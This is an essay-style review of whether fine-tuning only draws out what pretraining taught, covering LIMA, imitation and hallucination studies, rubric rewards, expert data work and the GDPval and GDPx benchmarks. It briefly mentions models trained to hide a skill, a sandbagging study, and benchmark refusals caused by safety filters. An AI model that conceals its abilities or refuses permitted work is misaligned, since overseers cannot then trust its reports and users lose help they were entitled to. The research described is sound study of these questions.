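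Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but it might plausibly have a similar effect. All the demonstrations share a tone, a layout and a level of care, so the parameter changes they produce largely add up. A particular fact may appear in only one demonstration, so the others do not reinforce it. Fine-tuning should therefore change a model's manner faster than it adds to its knowledge.

As with prompts, changing whom the model imitates cannot make its random samples more accurate than its best imitation of an expert. If accuracy keeps rising long after the model has settled on the right kind of author, the extra training is probably improving the imitation itself. The number of examples at which improvement stops is therefore evidence of whether fine-tuning only changed whom the model imitates or also made the imitation better.

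### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning or human rankings.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange forums on science and technology | 200 |
| Other Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking and travel | 200 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 |
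| Short fiction and poems from a Reddit writing forum | 150 |
| An existing collection of tasks such as summarising | 50 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 |

The researchers took top answers to highly rated Stack Exchange questions if readers had given the answer a score of at least 10. They then discarded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They picked the fiction by hand from the most popular posts, and wrote their own answers in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. The demonstrators were therefore mostly volunteers whose work other users liked, which is a reasonable sign of quality but does not show that they were experts.

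Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 other examples. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that 88% met the request and 50% were excellent.

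"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested which features of the data mattered by fine-tuning a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, and having ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from each source, training on varied questions from Stack Exchange gave significantly better results than training on wikiHow, where every request asks how to do something. Models trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than those trained on unfiltered ones. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to 16-fold made no difference.

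None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a conversation, and the model lost track of the request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 sample conversations and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to converse on any subject, so the base model must already have had most of that ability.

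Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis based on results like these. Their evidence supports the hypothesis's claim about format and style well, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. This is because crowd workers and ChatGPT judged which answers were more helpful, and their judgments don't measure how many answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that unlucky sampling can produce a poor answer.

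### Style improves before accuracy

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with known answers instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, programming, following instructions, or questions that require linking several facts. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

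$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but most of the curves had not levelled off within the range tested. Larger models also gained more from the same data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the errors that remained after training on different numbers of examples. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This is what one would expect if a model quickly learns which kind of text to write and then slowly gets better at writing it.

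A comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues shows why LIMA's judges could have missed this. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84% of the time and the GSM8K copy's less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o had evidently rewarded the style of a chat assistant, even in answers to mathematics problems.

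These results refute the claim that a thousand general examples are enough for every task, but they do not show that the later examples taught the models new mathematics. The GSM8K solutions break each problem into smaller questions, and a model might need many examples to apply that procedure reliably even if it could already do each step. The researchers' statistical argument is also inconclusive, because across training sizes the total number of mathematical errors correlated almost as closely with the number of formatting errors ($r^2 = 0.93$) as with the number of reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$).

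Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from reasoning inside the model. They trained only the output layer of Llama 2 base models to match the predictions of the corresponding chat models, assuming that changing this layer can restyle the text but cannot change how the rest of the network processes it.

| Model and test | Base model | New output layer only | Chat model |
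|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, school mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. It also removed all the toxic and unsafe answers in the tests, as the chat models did. Fine-tuning on the LIMA examples recovered only 5.8% of the gain in mathematics with the smaller model and 11.4% with the larger one.

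One problem was to find the total price of three kinds of pastry bought by the dozen. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", multiplied each price by the number of dozens and got all three subtotals right, but then added them up to \$894 instead of \$694. The chat model made no mistake. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the new output layer could reproduce almost all of the difference. This resembles the finding that starting with "Alright" made a base model better at competition mathematics.

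The example also shows that style and reasoning are hard to separate. Writing out the steps is a matter of layout, but it led the model to do calculations it had otherwise skipped. Chen and colleagues count that improvement as superficial. The base model could already do the multiplication, which is what matters for the retention claim. The remaining gap in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a change deeper in the network might either teach the model arithmetic or help it make better use of arithmetic it had already learned.

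### Counting the information that a model needs

Much of this dispute arises because nobody had defined "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the amount of information that somebody must add to a model. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ is

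$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a computer program, $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, and $P_\theta$ is the same program with free access to the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one that can use a pretrained model.

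No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a prompt, some contained demonstrations and code to fine-tune the model on them, and some contained a small set of extra parameters. Programs with prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, those with demonstrations at middle lengths, and those with extra parameters at the longest.

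They used the model itself to compress the prompts and demonstrations, so text that the model can predict adds very little to the compressed length. The program compresses each batch of demonstrations just before the model trains on it, so the total is nearly the same as the first term in the formula for excess description length. But task complexity measures how much information is needed to reach a given score, while excess description length subtracts the uncertainty that would remain after training.

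On GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That program is about the size of 90 words of uncompressed text, which is enough for a few hints about how to proceed but hardly enough to teach arithmetic and reading comprehension. Similarly, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

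Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program. This program was about 275 times as long as the 545-byte one but added only 6 percentage points, and even longer programs barely helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore agree with Raghavendra and colleagues that a few examples do not bring out a model's best performance. They respond by stating the target score explicitly, so that a task can be superficial at 72% but not at 95%. This makes the hypothesis clearer but also weaker, since it no longer sets a maximum program length or a minimum score.

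They also object to treating the output layer as the boundary of superficial knowledge. For Olmo3-7B, retraining that layer produced longer and less accurate programs than other methods did. A base model can therefore have useful knowledge that retraining its output layer alone cannot bring out.

Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for a high score. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 25 million bits on an instruction-following test. With the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. The best scores also rose. For example, the smaller model SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K.

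Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to describe how post-training draws out knowledge a model already has. But a short program for a post-trained model shows only that the skill is somewhere in its parameters. The program would be equally short if post-training had taught the skill from scratch. The researchers point out that the two models' post-training had included the training data for both tests. The 545-byte program is better evidence for the retention claim because it worked on a base model.

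The longest programs are much less informative. The base version of SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. A program that large can replace every parameter, so the gain could easily include new skill. Pretraining still helped, since the best score for pretrained Olmo3-7B was 67.6%, compared with 1.1% for an untrained copy.

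### A thousand worked solutions

School mathematics falls short of expert work. The most prominent attempt to repeat LIMA's result on harder problems is s1, a 2025 model from researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, each with a long written solution. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the fine-tuning took about seven hours of graphics processor time in total and would cost a few tens of dollars.

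The researchers selected questions for quality, difficulty and diversity, and reported that results got worse if they neglected any of the three. They first removed low-quality material, then accepted 384 examples directly because they considered them especially good, a choice that *Deep Learning for Physicists* calls subjective. They estimated difficulty by counting the tokens in each solution, assuming that harder questions need longer solutions. They also controlled how long the finished model worked on a problem by cutting its reasoning short or adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, and its accuracy rose with more reasoning.

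A stronger model, Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental, wrote all thousand solutions, and none came from skilled people. Fine-tuning on them may therefore have done more than bring out reasoning ability the model already had. The developers of the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had also already post-trained it, so the result is weak evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

A thousand long solutions can also teach more than a thousand short answers, because they show when to check a result and when to abandon an approach. Yue and colleagues' comparison makes this a serious possibility, since a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. A useful control would be to fine-tune the starting model on its own correct solutions to the same questions, found by repeated sampling. If that worked as well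 as fine-tuning on Gemini's solutions, elicitation would explain the gain, but if it worked much worse, the model had probably learned something from Gemini's solutions.

### Does the demonstrators' skill matter?

If fine-tuning elicits expert patterns by showing a model whom to imitate, a model fine-tuned on experts' demonstrations should produce better work than one fine-tuned on the same number of novices' demonstrations. Few published studies seem to have tested this directly. Most studies of demonstrations vary their number, or change their quality and something else at the same time.

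LIMA's comparison of filtered and unfiltered answers comes close to testing the effect of demonstrators' skill, because both sets had 2,000 examples. The filter removed answers that readers had rated poorly, but it also removed short answers, very long answers and those written in the first person. Some of the half-point gain could therefore come from a more consistent style, particularly because ChatGPT judged the results. s1 varied the questions, but the same model wrote every solution. The ChessFormer experiments varied the players' skill but trained new models from scratch, so they tested what a model can learn from weak players, not what demonstrations can elicit from a model already trained on the work of people with varying skill.

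A better experiment would collect answers to the same set of requests from novices, competent practitioners and experts. Editors would bring the answers to the same length and tone without correcting the content. The researchers would then fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each set of answers, repeating the training with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. They would test the models on problems with known answers and on open-ended work that specialists judge blind. If the model mainly learns whom to imitate, the advantage of the expert set should appear with few examples and stop growing as more are added. If the model learns the skill itself from the demonstrations, the advantage should keep growing and be largest on problems similar to those in the training set.

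Researchers have trained models to hide a skill and found that a few demonstrations can restore it, but they knew beforehand that the models had the skill.

### Copying a stronger model

A more common design uses a powerful model as the demonstrator. This is cheap, and it shows the problem with expert demonstrations clearly, because the demonstrator knows things that the learner does not. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers. One training set contained conversations that users had posted online, covering a wide range of subjects. The other had 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge.

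The broad imitation seemed to work very well at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But accuracy on tests of knowledge and programming did not improve, and sometimes fell. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that the models answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Model | Base model | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
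|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style thoroughly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, an imitation model followed the same structure as ChatGPT, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong, which crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss.

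On the mixture account, the demonstrations had changed which author the model imitated without giving it that author's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge it already has. They found that a larger base model helped far more than additional imitation data, and they warn that training on a better model's answers may even do harm by teaching the weaker model to guess.

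The success of narrow imitation supports their description. Six thousand questions can cover only a small part of general knowledge, so most of the gain probably came from training the LLaMA models to give short answers using facts they had already learned in pretraining. Some could have come from overlap between the questions ChatGPT wrote and the test questions.

s1 shows that imitation is not always a false promise. Several differences probably matter. Its starting model was much stronger than LLaMA 13B, its training concentrated on hard reasoning problems, and its demonstrations included the intermediate work. A finished chat answer contains a conclusion but seldom the knowledge or calculation behind it, so a weaker model can copy the form of the conclusion without being able to reach it. The same applies to human experts. A consultant's final report may be a worse demonstration than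 the notes and calculations that led to it.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) later tested the warning about guessing carefully in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. All the training answers were correct, and the test questions were about other facts.

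They first sorted the facts by how well the model knew them. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. They labeled a fact "highly known" if all ten greedy answers were right, "maybe known" if only some were, and "weakly known" if no greedy answer was right but at least one sample was. If all 170 attempts failed, they labeled the fact "unknown". About 36% of the facts in the collection were unknown.

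The model took much longer to learn the unknown facts than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. With more training, the model learned them too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple equation describes this quite well:

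$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the other two symbols are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned from it. If half the facts in the set are unknown, learning all the known ones raises the predicted accuracy to about 40.5%. Learning all the unknown ones as well lowers it to 36.4%.

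Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on sets of equal size, each containing one kind of fact. The last column gives accuracy on highly known test facts. A well-trained model should get nearly all of these right.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
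| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered questions about highly known facts correctly every time. After long training on unknown facts, it got nearly half of them wrong. The training had made existing knowledge harder to retrieve, so poor performance after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the base model lacked the knowledge.

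The best training set contained facts that the model sometimes got right. It raised accuracy on maybe known test facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for a set of highly known facts. The training set included none of those test facts, so the gain is good evidence of elicitation. But accuracy on weakly known facts reached only 17.2% even with the training set that worked best for them, and that set damaged performance elsewhere. Evidently, some answers that appear when the model is sampled repeatedly are hard to make reliable.

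Accuracy measures invention only indirectly, but it serves reasonably well here because the model always gave an answer, so each error was a false statement. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings that may explain the errors. In 2024, Katie Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the same way as the answers it was trained on for unfamiliar questions. If those answers were confident factual claims, the model makes confident claims too. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. The first explanation suggests a remedy: include demonstrations in which the response to a question the model can't answer is an admission of ignorance.

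These results don't rule out adding knowledge through fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's training data ended. They reported that a model already fine-tuned to answer questions in several steps learned and used the new facts better than the base model. The earlier fine-tuning had raised accuracy on direct questions about the events from 8% to 32%, even though it contained nothing about them. This may be because some answers were easy to guess, or because the pretraining data extended past its official cutoff.

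Adding knowledge this way takes a lot of data, though. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation by one of the researchers behind s1, still describes learning from small specialised collections of text as "highly data-inefficient". Yang proposes having a language model generate a large and varied body of text from the small collection, so that the same facts recur in many forms, and then training on the generated text. With ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred documents by a leading specialist, a model would probably pick up the specialist's manner long before the specialist's knowledge.

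## Expert data and comparisons with professionals in current practice

Most published fine-tuning experiments used demonstrations from volunteers, crowd workers or other models. AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this kind of work, on a scale no academic study could match. News reports and a few papers describe what these people do and how the finished models compare with professionals. There is much less evidence of how much their work contributes to the models' performance.

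### From screened contractors to specialists

In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT by training it on people's demonstrations and rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired these people as contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates labelled sensitive texts and ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI checked how well they agreed with its own researchers. It also asked them which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) gives the number of contractors as 40.

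This screening favoured careful people who shared the researchers' judgment, regardless of profession. If a contractor could not tell a cardiologist's answer from a fluent layperson's, the contractor's rankings would not train the model to prefer the cardiologist's.

Companies now recruit specialists for this work. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, follows Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She works through Mercor, which supplies tens of thousands of experts to AI developers. Chiao turns cases from her practice into questions, some in a worried parent's words and some in the jargon of an intake form. Mercor's experts grade the model's answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that they write after consulting others in their field. When an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, Chiao writes a better one, which is in effect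 a demonstration.

According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report by Dagens PS, experts also write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answer. Writing such problems is becoming difficult in some fields. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who does this work for the data company Surge AI, constructs problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

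Mercor's advertisements offer doctors \$110 to \$250 an hour, finance specialists \$60 to \$180 and lawyers \$60 to \$150. The average AI trainer earns \$31, according to salary data compiled by Mercor. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported an advertised rate of \$400 for attorneys. Advertised rates can exceed what people earn, and Dagens PS also describes complaints about unpaid tests. Still, the gap suggests that someone is willing to pay several times as much for professional judgment as for a layperson's.

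Some of the work professionals do to train AI may supply information that finished documents leave out. Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers*, a summary of a Bloomberg article, describes professionals breaking their jobs down into steps.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

For reinforcement learning, a program can score a mathematical answer or a piece of code, but not medical advice. A rubric divides the expert's judgment into small questions that another language model can answer with yes or no. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from Scale AI, calculate the reward for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ as

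$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion.

One of their training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient. The table shows how two invented answers score on a simplified version of this question's rubric, which uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each category of criterion. Answer A calls the acidosis severe, calculates the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and warns against rapid correction, but includes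 no calculation.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
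| Notes that the acidosis is severe | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of rapid correction | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | | **2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The dangerous answer scores slightly higher, though an expert reading both would readily choose the other. Reducing the expert's judgment to a sum of rubric scores lost some of it. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge treat one serious fault as decisive. This version did best overall. They describe fixed sums as sometimes brittle.

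In training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, a judge model (GPT-4o mini) scores them against a rubric, and GRPO uses the scores to adjust the model. The rubric rewards only what the expert considers important, so the model's wording can vary. Training the model to imitate an expert's answer would instead push it towards each of the expert's words, including those that have nothing to do with quality.

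As in other reinforcement learning, the reward can act only on answers the model writes. But if one answer has the right dose and another the right calculation, training can make both more common, until the model regularly includes both in one answer. Most of this looks like elicitation, but the model can also learn new facts from the reward, such as the 150 mEq in the rubric, after first getting them right by luck.

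### A comparison of ways to use expert judgment

Gunjal and colleagues compared several uses of expert input on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
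| Reward from a judge that also sees an expert's answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from experts' answers | 35.9% |

Expert answers worked much better as a standard for grading than as text to copy (31.7% against 20.4%). Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model derived from an expert's answer, which suggests that a good answer already contains most of what physicians would put in a rubric.

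Rubrics that a model wrote alone raised the score by 8.1 points over a plain rating, and access to an expert's answer added another 3.9. Gunjal and colleagues emphasise the second gain as a sign that expert guidance is crucial. It clearly helped, but about two-thirds of the improvement came from having a specific checklist at all, which weakens the case for buying expert data. Specificity also mattered in another of their experiments, where a single generic list did worse than criteria written for each question.

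HealthBench also favours this kind of training, because it scores answers with rubrics much like those used as rewards. Experts' answers may be short, and a model that copies them will miss criteria that a longer answer would meet. Some of the imitation model's poor score could therefore reflect the marking scheme rather than worse medical advice. A separate experiment in science partly addresses this concern, since training with rubrics also raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions, by up to a relative 7% over training with plain ratings.

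Rubrics are now useful even where a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps in solutions whose final answer is right.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known test of how finished models compare with professionals. OpenAI recruited people from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors, with at least four years' experience in their field and an average of 14. For each task, an expert wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed, and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, legal memo or slide deck. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert an average of about seven hours each.

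For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the models'. They saw the request, the files and the unlabelled results, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The win rate of OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. When GPT-5 lost, other experts most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

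These comparisons are noisy. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and when new graders rated GPT-5's losses again, they preferred the model's version in 23% of the ratings. OpenAI rechecked only the losses, but rechecking the wins would probably have reversed some of those too. Each task also compares the model with only one professional's work, so a win means that the model beat one experienced person on one occasion, not that it matched the best in the field.

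Scores have risen quickly since then. A summary of *GDPval* for the 2026 ICLR conference put the top model at roughly 74% wins and ties. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these figures come from OpenAI, and they count ties as successes, so 84.9% means graders preferred the professional's work about 15% of the time.

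OpenAI has since moved on to GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without the underlying scores, we can't tell from this gain how either model compares with a professional.

Complaints about the middling work of GPT-3 or the first ChatGPT are therefore a poor guide to current assistants. When the best ones get a complete description of an ordinary professional task, they usually produce work that a member of the profession considers at least as good as a colleague's. GDPval tests work such as spreadsheets and reports, so its results are much weaker evidence about fiction or original thought. OpenAI promotes GPT-6.2 Astra as writing with fewer generic takeaways and less filler, so it evidently thought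 its earlier models still had too much of both.

### Tests from outside the developers

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a much harder test with 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Fourteen specialist companies helped make the tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored just 12%. In an update later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

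Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a summary for business readers, describes a finance task in which the model must find the facts of a private equity deal among about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In GDPval, by contrast, the request usually contains or points to everything the model needs. Finding out what matters is a large part of professional work, and a model that writes good memos can still be bad at that search.

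The 12% measures how often a model passes a task, while GDPval's 84.9% measures how often graders accept a model's work as equal to a person's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Without scores for professionals on the same tasks and time limits, nobody can tell how far below them 12% is. Some of the failures were refusals caused by safety filters, which lowered certain models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment regardless of whether those models had the skill.

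OpenAI found similarly uneven results in its own research work. Its agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on running models efficiently.

A newer model can also do worse at professional tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted GDPval to rank models against each other and found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means the older model should win about 56% of their comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its lower rating may come from stopping sooner rather than having less knowledge.

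### Roles, context and criteria in developers' prompts

OpenAI's guide for programmers lists roles as one kind of prompt, but in its own tests the company relies mainly on stating what good work requires.

To improve GPT-5's results on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a page of instructions without calling the model an expert. They told it to turn each page of its work into an image, check for cut-off or overlapping text, and compare the files with the user's request. The share of tasks in which GPT-5 inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. GPT-5 could already look at images and correct a layout, so this is a clear case of elicitation in a post-trained model.

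OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a similar prompt for a coding test, again without assigning the model an expert role. The prompt tells the model to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions, and states the goal as "clean, mergeable code".

Some GDPval tasks include a role. One casts the model as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, but it also specifies who will use the document, which two files contain the procedure, and how the result should look. The model mostly learns from the role where the work takes place. Because the tasks came with such details, GDPval cannot measure how models perform without them.

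Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. Experts had written the full requests, so some of GPT-5's success on those came from the experts' knowledge of what to ask for.

Users now often give a model an example document to match. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than its earlier models at following a user's templates and imitating the user's writing and visual style. A firm's best past report could therefore serve as both a demonstration and a set of criteria, if the user can tell which report is best. This approach focuses on the task, which is consistent with the Wharton trial's advice to try task-specific instructions before expert roles.

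### Why a better release does not isolate the value of experts

Several changes besides the growth of expert hiring could help explain the rise in GDPval scores over the same period. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, along with targeted training for professional environments. Models have also gained better tools for handling files and more time to reason. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving the same model more reasoning effort improved its GDPval results without new expert data.

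Expert-written tasks can also raise a model's test score without making it more skilled in general. Professionals who write training tasks for a developer will produce requests much like those in GDPval, which other professionals wrote in a similar way. A model trained on these requests may learn what graders expect from a legal memo without getting better at legal work. OpenAI has also published 220 of the GDPval tasks, which developers could use to guide changes to their models even if they never train on them directly.

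Developers hire tens of thousands of experts, which is some evidence that they find continuing value in expert work. This does not necessarily count against the superficial alignment hypothesis, which suggests that a thousand good examples could be enough to bring out everything a model has learned. Developers may need that many people to cover hundreds of specialities, each with its own standards, or to test models as well as train them. They may also be buying more expert work than they need, because a company that fears falling behind will not wait for a controlled trial of whether the work helps.

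The experiment suggested for novices' and experts' demonstrations would also work for rubrics. A developer could train separate copies of one base model on rubrics written by professionals, by laypeople and by a model, then have professionals blindly judge the results on tasks from a source not used in training. Gunjal and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind, but they didn't include laypeople's rubrics and they scored the final results with a rubric.
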